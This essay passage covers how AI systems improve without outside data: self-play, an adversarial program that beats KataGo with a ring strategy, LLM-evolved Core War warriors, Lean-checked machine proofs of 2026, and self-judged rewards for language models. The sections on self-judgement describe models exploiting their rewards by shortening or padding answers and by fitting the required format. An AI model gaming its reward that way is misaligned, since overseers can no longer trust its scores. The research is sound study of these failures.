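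Simione and Nolfi instead keep some opponents out of training. They train ten robots from a population of 80 against ten opponents with different weaknesses. They then test the robots against all 80 opponents and discard any robot that improved only against its training opponents. The simulated robots made lasting progress, and their behaviour often became more complex. All the test opponents came from the same simulation, so this remedy for overfitting needs no observation of the world.

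Players can also stop improving because they settle into an easy pattern. In *What makes a good co-evolutionary learning environment?*, Blair and Pollack call this a kind of collusion. Two copies of a program may keep drawing, take turns giving away games, or play only one style and never learn to handle another. The resulting strategy can do well in self-play but be weak against other opponents.

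Backgammon makes this difficult because draws are impossible and the dice keep leading the players into new positions. When Pollack and Blair had their best-known network play itself, each side's chance of winning usually stayed between about 15% and 85% while the two sides could still hit each other's pieces. Most moves could therefore still affect the result, and the network could learn from them. Chess has no dice, so AlphaZero adds some randomness when it explores moves.

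In *Why Playing Against Diverse and Challenging Opponents Speeds Up Coevolution*, Benford and Lehre (2025) prove that the choice of opponents can make an enormous difference. They study a game with n challenges in a row. One player sets each challenge in one of two forms, and the other responds. The players swap roles only when the responder makes a mistake, and whoever is the responder at the end wins.

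Early mistakes almost never matter against an opponent that responds at random. If a player makes a mistake with 20 challenges left, the opponent must answer all 20 correctly to exploit it, which happens about once in a million games. The player therefore has almost no chance to learn from the mistake. Benford and Lehre show that, for some versions of the game, any evolutionary method that trains only against random opponents almost certainly needs at least 2^(n/8) games to find a perfect strategy, where n is the number of challenges. Doubling n squares this minimum.

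If the opponents evolve as well, a suitable method is very likely to find a perfect strategy in a number of games that grows only slightly faster than the square of the number of challenges. The opponents must be strong enough to punish mistakes and varied enough to use both forms of each challenge. This benefit comes from the structure of the game, unlike the free lunch that a champion can get even when payoffs have no pattern.

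### Beating a superhuman program

Self-play can also leave a very strong program with weaknesses that its usual opponents never exploit. KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned mainly through self-play, is far stronger than any human. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and other researchers trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. By 2023, the second program was winning more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well in general.

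The attacker's most successful strategy is to get KataGo to surround a small group of stones with a large ring, then slowly surround the ring itself. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it can no longer be saved. People can learn the strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without computer help during play.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. Researchers later tested that fix and two other defences: repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. All three helped against known attacks, but newly trained attackers could still beat every defended program, usually with another version of the ring.

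An isolated system could have found this weakness, since the attacker needed only the rules of Go and a copy of KataGo. The failure is therefore not evidence that KataGo needed to observe the world. But it shows that a program can play millions of exactly scored games and still have a serious gap in its skill, which its own results may not reveal. The failed repairs also suggest that finding one example of a weakness is much easier than removing all weaknesses of the same kind.

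### An arms race between programs

In Go, every player faces the same board and a fixed set of moves. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) studied a more open contest, the programming game Core War. Two or more programs, called warriors, share the memory of a simulated computer and try to make each other crash. Warriors can copy themselves, search for opponents, or overwrite any instruction in memory, including their own. The simulator determines exactly which ones survive.

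A small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes new warriors and modifies old ones. The system sorts warriors by how much memory they use and how many processes they start, and keeps the best one of each type. This preserves unusual designs that may later lead to better ones. In each round, the system searches for a warrior that does well against all the winners of earlier rounds.

Without this process, the language model's warriors beat an average of only 1.7% of human-written ones. The researchers then evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human ones. Together, these specialists could beat or tie with 96.3% of the human warriors, but individually they did so against an average of only 27.9%. So most had learned to beat one opponent without becoming good at Core War.

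When the system ran for many rounds against its own earlier winners, the warriors became better at beating human-written opponents that were not used in training. One warrior beat about 80% of the human-written ones. When the system kept ten rounds of past winners as opponents instead of only the last winner, it produced 77% fewer cycles in which one warrior beat a second, the second beat a third, and the third beat the first.

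The warriors evolved without feedback from outside the simulator, but the runs began with human-written warriors, and the language model had learned to program from human text. Kumar and colleagues note that random changes to the code could in principle replace the language model, but most would produce programs that don't work, so the search would be far slower.

The arms race also slowed. Across 96 runs with different starting warriors, the winners became more alike in how they performed, though not in their code, and changed less from round to round. Some of this slowing is built into the method, because each new winner is a smaller share of the opposition and so changes the task less than the one before. The second opponent makes up half of the opposition in its first round, but the hundredth only one per cent. The contest increasingly rewarded one general style of play, even though Core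 War allows an enormous variety of programs.

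## What does mathematics found by machines show?

Mathematics gives a machine far more varied problems than Core War does, and the machine needs no opponent to supply them. The axioms of arithmetic alone have infinitely many consequences, and a machine can check a proof without measuring anything. Mathematics is therefore the clearest test of how far a machine can get by searching internally.

Most of the systems in this section use a proof checker called Lean. A person or a program writes a statement in Lean's formal language and then a proof, which Lean checks step by step. Suppose the statement is that the first n odd numbers add up to n². A command for induction replaces it with two smaller goals. The first is that the statement holds when n is 0, and the second is that if it holds for n, it also holds for n + 1. The second goal comes down to the equation n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)². A command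 for algebra can prove both. If the proof didn't prove the first goal, Lean would reject it, however convincing the rest looked.

Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. For example, subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. Someone who forgets this when translating a problem may end up with a correct proof of a different statement.

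### Training on a million problems

AlphaProof, which Thomas Hubert and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, is a Google DeepMind program that learns to write Lean proofs. It treats proving as a one-player game. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a position consists of the current goal and the facts proved so far, and a move is a proof command such as induction. The reward is 1 if Lean accepts the finished proof and 0 otherwise. AlphaProof learns from its own searches, as AlphaZero did at chess. AlphaZero's network started with random weights, but AlphaProof's was a language model already trained on text, mathematics and computer code.

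AlphaProof also needs statements to prove. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), another language model translated about a million ordinary-language problems, from school exercises to Olympiad questions, into Lean, and the main training used about 80 million formal statements. A mistranslated problem can still be useful practice, because the result is usually a statement that AlphaProof can try to prove.

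A program rewarded with 0 or 1 learns nothing from a problem so hard that every attempt fails, because every attempt earns the same reward. AlphaProof therefore generates many variants of the problem, such as special cases or similar statements about different numbers, and trains on those. Some are easy enough to prove, and each success adjusts the network, which may eventually prove the original.

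AlphaProof performed at silver-medal level on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), a system called Aristotle reached gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad, and two others solved all twelve problems of that year's Putnam competition for university students. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) reports that by May 2026, a language model working with Lean had solved nine open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős.

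### Starting from the axioms

All of these systems began with a great deal of human mathematics. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes Minimo, a program meant to do without it. Minimo starts with a network with random weights and the axioms of one subject: propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory (the study of symmetry).

Minimo makes up its own conjectures and tries to prove them. A random network would mostly produce nonsense, such as "7 plus equals", so at each point the program allows only symbols that can still lead to a well-formed statement. The same network also guides the search for proofs, and it learns from the results to propose conjectures that the program can prove, but only with difficulty. As the program gets better at proving, conjectures that were hard become easy, so it has to look for harder ones.

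Minimo got better at both conjecturing and proving in all three subjects, with no human theorems to learn from. It is the closest thing mathematics has to AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go, but its results are much more modest because it stayed within elementary subjects. Later systems can do more with conjectures. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes cases in which algorithms formulate a conjecture, prove it and verify the proof with little human help. But the large advances since 2024 have come from models first trained on human mathematics, and none from a successor to Minimo that started with axioms alone.

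### The proofs of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a flow that starts out smooth can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite. OpenAI proved that it can if a suitable outside force acts on the fluid. According to Quanta Magazine, such a force could represent gravity or a propeller, and the prize problem concerns smooth forces.

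About 10,000 AI agents found this proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). If all of them ran the whole time, one agent would have needed about a century to do the same work. How much of the method the agents devised themselves is disputed. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took it up after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI has denied all such allegations. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger, heavily AI-assisted proof in which the fluid blows up without any outside force.

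The physicist Matt Strassler, in a post on the blog collection Planet Musings (2026), points out that OpenAI's result is a counterexample, and that finding one is much easier than proving that none exists. But not all of the other proofs from that autumn were counterexamples.

One of them settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns colouring the points of a network. Each link between two points has a rule that determines the colour of one from the colour of the other. Suppose there are three points and two colours, and the first point must match the second, the second must match the third, and the first must differ from the third. Any colouring breaks at least one rule. If all the rules can be satisfied, a solution is easy to find, since one point's colour determines the colours of all the points linked to it. According to the conjecture, the problem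 becomes extremely hard as soon as a few rules conflict. With enough colours, it is NP-hard even to distinguish a network where 99% of the rules can be satisfied from one where at most 1% can, which means that researchers expect no efficient method to exist.

*New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) describes four papers in which human mathematicians got about halfway to a proof. At the time, some experts still expected the conjecture to turn out false. OpenAI released a complete proof on 6 October 2026, with a version for Lean.

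It was one of 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released that day. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026), a newsletter article, reports that a single model produced them, mostly from one prompt per problem, with an average of three hours of computing per solution. The model had tried about 4,000 problems. Even if every manuscript had settled a different problem, it would have succeeded on fewer than one in five. A list of successes doesn't show how reliable a system is unless the failures are published too. OpenAI's mathematical advisers have asked AI companies to say how they select problems, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*.

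In early November, the company Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture compares how many bits quantum and ordinary computers need to read to answer a yes-or-no question about a long string of random bits. The theorem shows that the gap can't be exponential on most inputs. If a quantum computer needs 20 readings, some fixed power of 20 is enough for an ordinary computer, whereas an exponential gap could require 2^20, or about a million. The Quantum Insider reports in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) that the company's system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run.

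This conjecture also shows what an exact check adds. In *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, Aaronson (2019) announced a proof by Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein, then added that they had withdrawn it because another mathematician had found an apparently fatal flaw in one of its lemmas. Lean has verified the 2026 proof. Human experts have also gone through it and understood it, according to Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026).

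### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous of these results came on 20 November, when Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had developed with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. It states that every zero of the function, apart from some well-understood ones, lies on a particular line. Computers can test individual zeros, but there are infinitely many, so these tests cannot prove the hypothesis.

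Machines had already made partial progress in the months before. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to settle the hypothesis, but had raised the proven minimum share of zeros that satisfy it from 41.6% to 67.2%. OpenAI's October release included a proof that a whole strip near the line's far side contains no zeros, which Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* calls an important stepping stone.

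The complete proof took about six weeks. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) says Alpöge directed the search towards certain approaches while Claude proposed and developed arguments. Alpöge says Claude far outpaced him near the end and he hadn't mastered all the mathematics it used. So the machine did much of the work, but a person decided where to begin.

The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files, far too much for anyone to read. But volunteers from the Lean community confirmed it within a day by compiling every file, running the proof through several independently written checkers and making sure that it used no extra assumptions. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two separate tools compared the theorem with the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's standard library, a check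 that the right statement had been proved.

### Does the search only recombine what people knew?

A sceptic could say that the machines only rearranged human ideas, and that was a reasonable description of the result that first impressed many mathematicians, in May 2026. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that a square grid is nearly the best arrangement. An OpenAI model found a better one, whose gain over the grid compounds by about one per cent each time the number of points doubles. The conjecture had ruled out any gain that keeps compounding like this.

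The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* explains that the model's tools came from algebraic number theory, where they had been standard for decades. The model took pieces of a fixed size from richer and richer number systems. The more obvious approach, taking larger and larger pieces of a single number system, only gives Erdős's original figure. The mathematician Thomas Bloom thought that a human would have needed to spend a lot of time on the problem, assume Erdős was wrong, think of translating the grid into number theory and know a specialised branch of that field. An Ars Technica article reprinted by SoylentNews (2026) concluded that the model applied existing ideas cleverly but introduced no new technique.

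The Unique Games proof is harder to describe this way. Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, called the proof's construction completely new. This is one expert's judgement, but few people were better placed to tell whether the construction was new.

In the strictest sense, every Lean proof is a recombination, whether a human or a machine wrote it, because it consists of permitted steps applied to axioms and earlier theorems. If "recombination" means that the main idea was already in the literature, the word fits the result from May but, on Moshkovitz's account, not the one from October. Search inside a machine can therefore produce ideas that are new to the people who know a subject best, even though the theorem already followed from the axioms.

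### What the machines started with

The models had learned from centuries of human mathematics, so these results don't show that a machine could have reached them from the axioms alone. According to Not Boring's *Weekly Dose of Optimism #221*, Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, noted that the Riemann proof appears to draw on modern work in arithmetic geometry and the Langlands programme, a large body of theory that connects number theory with symmetry.

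This inheritance mostly saved time, because people had already done much of the searching and had recorded which definitions proved useful. Observation shaped some of those definitions, since people developed calculus partly to describe the motion of planets. The gap between Minimo and the systems of 2026 suggests that this head start matters a great deal, but we can't use the gap to measure how much, because the later systems also had far more computing power.

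Strassler also points out that physics still needs experiments to choose between theories. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that the theory of the strong nuclear force makes mathematical sense. Strassler responded that physicists already knew this from experiment but would be glad of the proof.

### Does proving theorems make a better prover?

Self-improvement depends largely on whether one proof helps with the next. There is good evidence that it does within a training run. AlphaProof could solve some problems only after practising on variants of them, and Minimo got better at proving as it trained on its own conjectures. Both systems were corrected only by an exact check inside the machine.

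The famous proofs of autumn 2026 provide much less evidence. A single model produced OpenAI's October results, so they look like many separate attempts by one prover rather than a series in which each success strengthened it. The order of the partial results on the Riemann hypothesis doesn't settle whether success strengthens a prover, because the models were also improving for other reasons. A theorem can still help a fixed model if it goes into a library that later proofs can use, as LEGO-Prover's lemmas do.

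How much a proof helps may depend on its form. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* reports that Tao complained mathematicians had learned almost nothing from the Riemann proof and compared the process to strip-mining. A 17-million-line proof that nobody can follow establishes a fact but offers no obvious method. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that the proof has since been shortened to 300,000 lines and then to 76,000, and that some mathematicians are starting to understand it. Shortening a proof requires no observation of the environment, and it makes a general method easier to spot.

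A theorem might also help by speeding up the machine's own calculations. Most of a neural network's computing time goes to multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The best known methods for an n-by-n matrix took about n^2.37 steps, and one of the October results lowers the exponent to 2.25. Doubling n then multiplies the work by about 4.8 instead of 5.2. But thezvi notes that nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice, so this advance in mathematics has not yet improved the machine itself.

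It is also unsettled whether the skill carries over to other subjects, as general intelligence requires. Two articles raise opposite possibilities, and neither offers a test. In Mint's *AI is powerful enough to crack our hardest math problems*, the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers guesses that a model with this skill will be able to do many other things. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* suggests that the skill may not extend far beyond fields like mathematics and coding.

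### Which theorems are worth proving?

Lean accepts a proof that 1,000,001 is odd, just as it would accept a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A machine designed only to produce correct theorems could generate trivial ones like the first forever, so it needs a standard besides correctness for choosing what to work on.

Minimo's standard is difficulty, which at least rules out the odd numbers. But a statement can be hard to prove and still be pointless. For example, working out the exact state of a row of cells after a million steps of rule 30 takes a long calculation, and the answer would help with almost nothing else.

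A better sign of a statement's value is how much other work depends on it. Mathematicians had proved many results that assumed the Riemann hypothesis, so its proof established all of them at once. Hundreds of studies relied on the exponential time hypothesis, the idea that some problems can be solved only by trying nearly every possible answer. OpenAI and Anthropic both disproved it in October 2026. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* quotes Ramamohan Paturi, a computer scientist who helped propose the hypothesis, as saying that the research built around it would not simply disappear.

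A machine could count such connections in its own library without observing the world, much as DreamCoder counts how often a routine recurs. But in these two cases, people had spent decades building the connections. A machine that started with nothing would have to develop a comparable body of work before the count became informative, and it might miss a statement whose uses had not yet been found.

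So far, people have mostly chosen the problems. OpenAI's model worked through a list of existing problems, and Alpöge chose the Riemann hypothesis. thezvi says that AI has not yet been shown to be better than people at making conjectures. Defector describes good conjectures as a limited resource that mathematicians replenish while struggling with old ones, guided by an intuition they call taste. If machines resolve the old problems within hours and nobody studies how, there may be fewer new ones. But machines may also find worthwhile side problems while attempting old ones, as Claude did when its failed attempt on the Riemann hypothesis produced the better bound on zeros.

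What counts as worthwhile mathematics depends on the aim. The mathematician William Thurston wrote in 1994 that mathematics succeeds when it helps people understand and think more clearly. A machine can't find out whether an explanation helped anyone without hearing from its readers. If the aim is only to become a better prover, the machine can test a theorem's value by itself. It can add the theorem to its library and check whether it then proves more of a held-back set of problems in the same time.

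## Can a language model improve by judging its own answers?

A machine can test whether a theorem makes it a better prover because a proof checker marks the results. Most questions people ask a language model have no such checker. No fixed rule can tell a good summary of a contract from a bad one, and even a school maths problem needs somebody to supply the right answer before a program can mark it. Letting the model mark its own work takes less human labour. The model writes several answers to each question, scores them, trains on the highest-scoring ones, then repeats the process. This self-judged score may be the model's confidence, a vote among its answers, or its verdict when prompted to judge whether an answer is correct.

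### Training without any scores

Suppose a model skipped the scoring and trained on everything it wrote. Zenil and colleagues show that it would have no reason to change. If the old model's outputs follow a probability distribution Q and the new model's follow R, the new model's average training loss is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) is the entropy of the old model's output, which the new model can't affect. D(Q‖R) measures how much the two models' output distributions differ. It is zero only when they are identical, so the new model does best by matching the old one exactly.

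In practice the copy is worse, because the student sees only a finite sample. Say an unusual phrase makes up one in a hundred of the items a model writes, and the next model trains on 100 items. There is a 37% chance that the phrase appears in none of them. A model that only copies the frequencies in its sample will then never produce it, and neither will any later model. Researchers call this gradual loss of variety and accuracy model collapse. Zenil and colleagues measure variety by the chance V that two random items differ. If each generation copies the frequencies in N samples from the one before, then on average

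V(next) = (1 − 1/N) × V

With 100 samples per generation, about 63% of the variety is gone after 100 generations.

That figure assumes replacement, where each generation trains only on the previous one's output. A developer can instead let data accumulate by keeping the original items and adding new ones. If the collection starts with 100 real items and every generation adds 100 samples drawn from it, the same arithmetic gives an average loss of less than 1% of the variety, however many generations follow. The loss stays small because the real items remain and each new batch is a smaller share of the collection. Zenil and colleagues cite several studies in which accumulation prevented the damage that replacement caused.

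Even a shrinking share of real data can be enough to remove a model's initial error. In another of their simplified models, each generation mixes the true distribution with the old model's. The initial error eventually disappears if the true distribution's share is a half, then a third, then a quarter and so on, but half of the error remains forever if the share shrinks faster, from a quarter to a ninth to a sixteenth and so on.

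An isolated machine can't keep sampling from the true distribution, but it can retain its old data, so model collapse is not inevitable. Avoiding collapse only stops a model from getting worse, but to improve, it needs some basis for preferring certain answers to others.

### Answers a model has but rarely gives

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, use the term "sharpening" for any process that shifts a model towards the answers it already scores highly. They ask how sharpening could help, since by the data processing inequality a model can't create information it doesn't have. They propose that a model may contain "hidden knowledge" that is hard to extract.

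Choosing the most likely word at each step can miss the most likely complete answer. For example, a model that writes two-word answers might start with "north" 60% of the time and "south" 40% of the time. After "north", three second words are equally likely, so each of those answers has a probability of 20%. After "south", one second word follows 90% of the time, so that answer has a probability of 36%. A program that always picks the most likely next word would start with "north" and end with a 20% answer.

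Finding a model's most likely answer is NP-hard in the worst case when answers are long, but the model can easily calculate the probability of any answer it is given. It can therefore write 50 answers, calculate the probability of each and keep the most probable one. If it then trains on the answers it keeps, it learns to produce such answers at the first attempt. AlphaGo Zero similarly trained its network on the results of its searches, although it also had the exact results of its games.

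Huang and colleagues tested the selection step on seven models and six tasks. Choosing the most likely of 50 answers often worked better than building one from the most likely word at each step. In one model they examined more closely, correct answers to maths problems tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones, which is why selection helped.

They also prove a limit on sharpening by sampling. If a model's favoured answer to a question has probability p, the model needs about 1/p attempts on average to produce it once. In the worst case, the number of samples that sharpening needs grows in proportion to the average of 1/p over all questions. An answer that the model gives once in ten attempts is easy to reinforce, but one that it gives once in a billion is practically impossible to reinforce. Methods that deliberately explore unusual answers can sometimes do better. All these guarantees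 concern only whether the model learns to give its favoured answer, not whether that answer is correct.

### When judging is easier than answering

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how useful a model's marking is. They compare the accuracy of all its answers with the accuracy of those it keeps after scoring them:

gap = accuracy of kept answers − accuracy of all answers

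The generation-verification gap is the increase in accuracy when a model keeps only the answers it judges to be good. If 50% of all its answers are right but 60% of the ones it keeps are, the gap is 10 percentage points. If the gap is zero, the model's choices are no more accurate than a random selection of its answers.

For trivia questions, the gap was close to zero. The largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion parameters, answered 41% correctly, and filtering its answers raised its accuracy by less than one percentage point. A model that gets the year of a battle wrong can only check its answer using the same stored knowledge that produced the error.

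Sudoku is very different, because looking for a repeated number is much easier than solving the puzzle. On four-by-four puzzles, the same model was right about 9% of the time, but about 26% of the answers it kept after checking were right. Smaller Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing, apparently because they couldn't carry out the checking steps reliably. The smallest models also failed to gain on ordinary maths problems. The gain from self-checking therefore depends on the model as well as the task.

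Larger models tended to judge their own answers better. With suitable scoring methods, the share of the possible improvement that filtering achieved rose steadily with the amount of computation used to pretrain the model. Combining different kinds of checks also helped. For the 72-billion-parameter model, filtering with the best single check improved results by 2.5 points, and keeping only answers that passed all three checks improved them by 3.7.

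Repeating the process had limited benefit, however. When Song and colleagues retrained models on their own filtered answers to maths problems, the gap almost vanished within two or three rounds. This happened about equally fast in models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. The answers also became less varied. Retraining made a model more likely to answer a question correctly at least once in a few attempts, but less likely to do so in many attempts.

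### What a vote does to an answer

Voting makes it possible to calculate this effect. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyse a method in which a model answers each question several times. Answers that agree with the most common one earn a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. Let p be the probability of the favoured answer before a round of training and q its probability afterwards. Training tries to make the following as large as possible:

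q − β × [q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

The first q is the average reward. The expression in brackets measures how far the model has moved from where it started, and β sets the penalty for moving. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to q is zero:

1 − β × [ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(p/(1 − p))] = 0

The odds of the favoured answer, q/(1 − q), are therefore e^(1/β) times what they were. Solving for q gives

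q = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

If β is 1, an answer that starts with a probability of 0.60 rises to 0.80 after one complete round, then to 0.92 and 0.97 after the next two. In real training, each round moves the probability only part of that distance, but in the same direction. The formula does not depend on whether the answer is right. He et al. prove that the probability approaches 1 as long as the same answer keeps winning the vote, and they extend the analysis to rewards based on confidence.

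If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time on 70 of 100 questions, and on the other 30 gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, its accuracy is 54%. After complete sharpening it always gives its most common answer, which raises its accuracy to 70% without any information from outside. But it now never answers the other 30 questions correctly, whereas before, ten attempts at any of them would almost certainly have included the right answer. Song and colleagues found this pattern. If the wrong answer were the more common one on 70 questions instead of 30, sharpening would reduce the model's accuracy from 46% to 30%.

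### Confidence as the only reward

Some of the best evidence for self-judgement comes from Intuitor, a method that Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards*. It rewards a model only for "self-certainty", which measures how unevenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, averaged over the whole answer. With only two possible tokens, an even split would score 0, a 90–10 split about 0.7 bits and a 99–1 split about 2.3 bits.

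Zhao and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 7,500 maths problems and compared Intuitor with training on the correct answers and with training on votes. The table gives the percentage of test questions that each version got right.

| Training signal | School maths (GSM8K) | Harder maths (MATH500) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 |
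| Correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 |
| Votes | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 |
| Confidence | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 |

The model improved nearly as much at maths without seeing correct answers as it did with them. It also improved at programming, which it had not practised. A smaller model went from 0.2% to 71% on the school problems. It is very unlikely to have learned arithmetic from its own confidence. Before the training it had been writing repetitive text, and the training brought out an ability it already had.

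Continuing such training can make a model worse. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained several models on the same collection of problems, using three measures of confidence as rewards. Most of the base models, which had learned only to predict text, improved for about 20 steps and then declined. With self-certainty as the reward, the 3-billion-parameter model that Zhao and colleagues had used scored 52% on MATH500 before training, 58% after 20 steps and 45% after 80.

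A sample of 496 of this model's responses suggests that it never got better at maths. At the start 291 were correct, but 31 of those did not give the answer in the required format. After 20 steps 289 were correct and only one of those had the wrong format, and after 40 steps only 261 were correct. Song and colleagues had also found that, in their first round of retraining, some models gained more than the gap could explain because they had learned the expected format.

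Some of the early failures came from too much checking. When asked to multiply eight sines together, one model found the right answer, 9/256, but kept checking it in other ways until it reached its length limit. Training later produced the opposite fault. After 80 training steps, the same model made a mistake adding up terms and gave the result without checking it. Its answers also contained fewer words such as "but", "wait" and "maybe", which often mark a change of mind.

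Not every model declined. One with extra mathematical training was still well above its starting level after 80 steps with each of the three rewards, and a 4-billion-parameter model did much better on MATH500 with one of them. Instruction-tuned models, already trained to follow requests, had little to gain. Zhang and colleagues tracked one through training with self-certainty as the reward, and its MATH500 score fell from 64% to 50%. They suggest that the model was already confident, so making it more confident could only do harm.

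### Why agreement can rise while accuracy falls

He et al. compared training by voting with training on correct answers, using a 1.7-billion-parameter model and about 17,000 maths problems. At first the two methods did equally well. Then, under voting, the model's answers agreed with one another more and more while its accuracy fell. The researchers varied the main settings for five kinds of self-judgement, and nearly every combination eventually failed. With the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems. They call this model collapse too, although the cause here is a misleading reward rather than the copying of finite samples.

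The voting formula doesn't predict such a decline because it treats each question separately and assumes that the same answer keeps winning. In the example with 100 questions, accuracy rises to 70% and stays there. But a real model uses one set of weights for all questions, so training on one can change its answer to another. Voting doesn't correct this drift. If the model came to answer "7" to every question, "7" would win every vote.

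Different scores fail in different ways when used as rewards. If the reward is the probability of the whole answer, the model learns to write very short answers, because each extra token lowers that probability. If the reward is average confidence per token, some models pad their answers with repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Voting and self-certainty failed more slowly than the other scores.

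Sharpening rarely corrects the answer to the problem it trains on. He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using a confidence reward. On 22 of them, the model only became more confident in its initial answer, whether right or wrong. Its answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

Training a model on one problem can still correct its answers to others, even when its most rewarded answers to the first are mostly wrong. In a second experiment, the model trained on six such problems, again one at a time, and each time it learned to answer two other problems correctly. It happened to be more confident in the right answers to those two, and training on a different problem made it more likely to give the answers it was confident in. These two problems had also gone from wrong to right in the first experiment, so the result deserves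 some caution.

Over 600 steps, the model collapsed when it trained on 512 or more problems, but not when it trained on 32 or 128. It even improved on two competition tests after training on 32 problems chosen because nearly all its votes on them were wrong. According to He and colleagues, the model probably adjusts its answers to so few problems without changing its general behaviour much.

### Where self-judgement holds up

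This makes self-judgement useful for test-time training, in which a model trains on the questions it has to answer, without seeing the solutions. He and colleagues had their model vote on 40 problems from a mathematics competition. Its accuracy rose and then held steady, and it also improved on problems from another competition. An isolated machine could do the same with any small set of hard questions, using spare computing time to improve its answers.

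He and colleagues also report that a model kept improving by judging its own answers on a much larger set of Countdown puzzles, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 7 and 13 make 34 as 3 × 7 + 13. Finding the expression takes some search, but checking it takes only arithmetic. The model attempted 4,000 puzzles and was prompted to judge each of its solutions. Around step 200, its judgements became less accurate as it found wrong solutions that it would accept. Their accuracy then recovered, and the model's real success rate kept rising. An instruction-tuned version started above 60% and passed 80%.

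He and colleagues class this as an external reward because it relies on checking being easier than solving (the generation-verification gap). But the model did the checking itself and could make mistakes, so I count it as self-judgement. The result shows that self-judgement need not fail quickly if the gap is large and the model can use it. The base model learned with one wording of the checking prompt but not with another, while the instruction-tuned model learned with both.

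Across seven models, voting made the reward inaccurate after 14 to 195 steps, depending on the model. The models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training on correct answers. Lasting longer suggests that a model's confidence was already a good guide to whether its answers were correct.

These experiments used models with at most 72 billion parameters, and many had fewer than 5 billion. The leading models of 2026 are far more capable and may judge themselves better, as the trend with training compute suggests. But when Song and colleagues retrained models, the gap closed just as quickly in the larger ones as in the smaller ones, so size alone may not remove the limit.

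### Running the code or taking a vote

Two systems from 2025, Absolute Zero and R-Zero, also write their own questions. They are useful to compare because only Absolute Zero has an exact way to check its answers.

Absolute Zero trains a model on programming tasks that it sets itself, and runs code to check its answers. For a program that doubles a number and adds one, the task could be to find the output when the input is 5, an input that gives 11, or a program that turns 5 into 11 and 6 into 13. R-Zero uses two copies of a model. One writes problems, and the other answers each problem several times. The most common answer counts as correct. The first copy gets the highest reward when the second is about 50% confident, which trains it to write problems of moderate difficulty.

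Suppose the solver wrongly believes that the doubling program turns 5 into 10. A vote would reinforce the mistake, but running the program gives 11 every time. As He and colleagues point out, a compiler's checks don't become less reliable as the model improves. R-Zero is also most prone to errors on the problems it targets, because when a solver is only half sure, its majority answer is often wrong.

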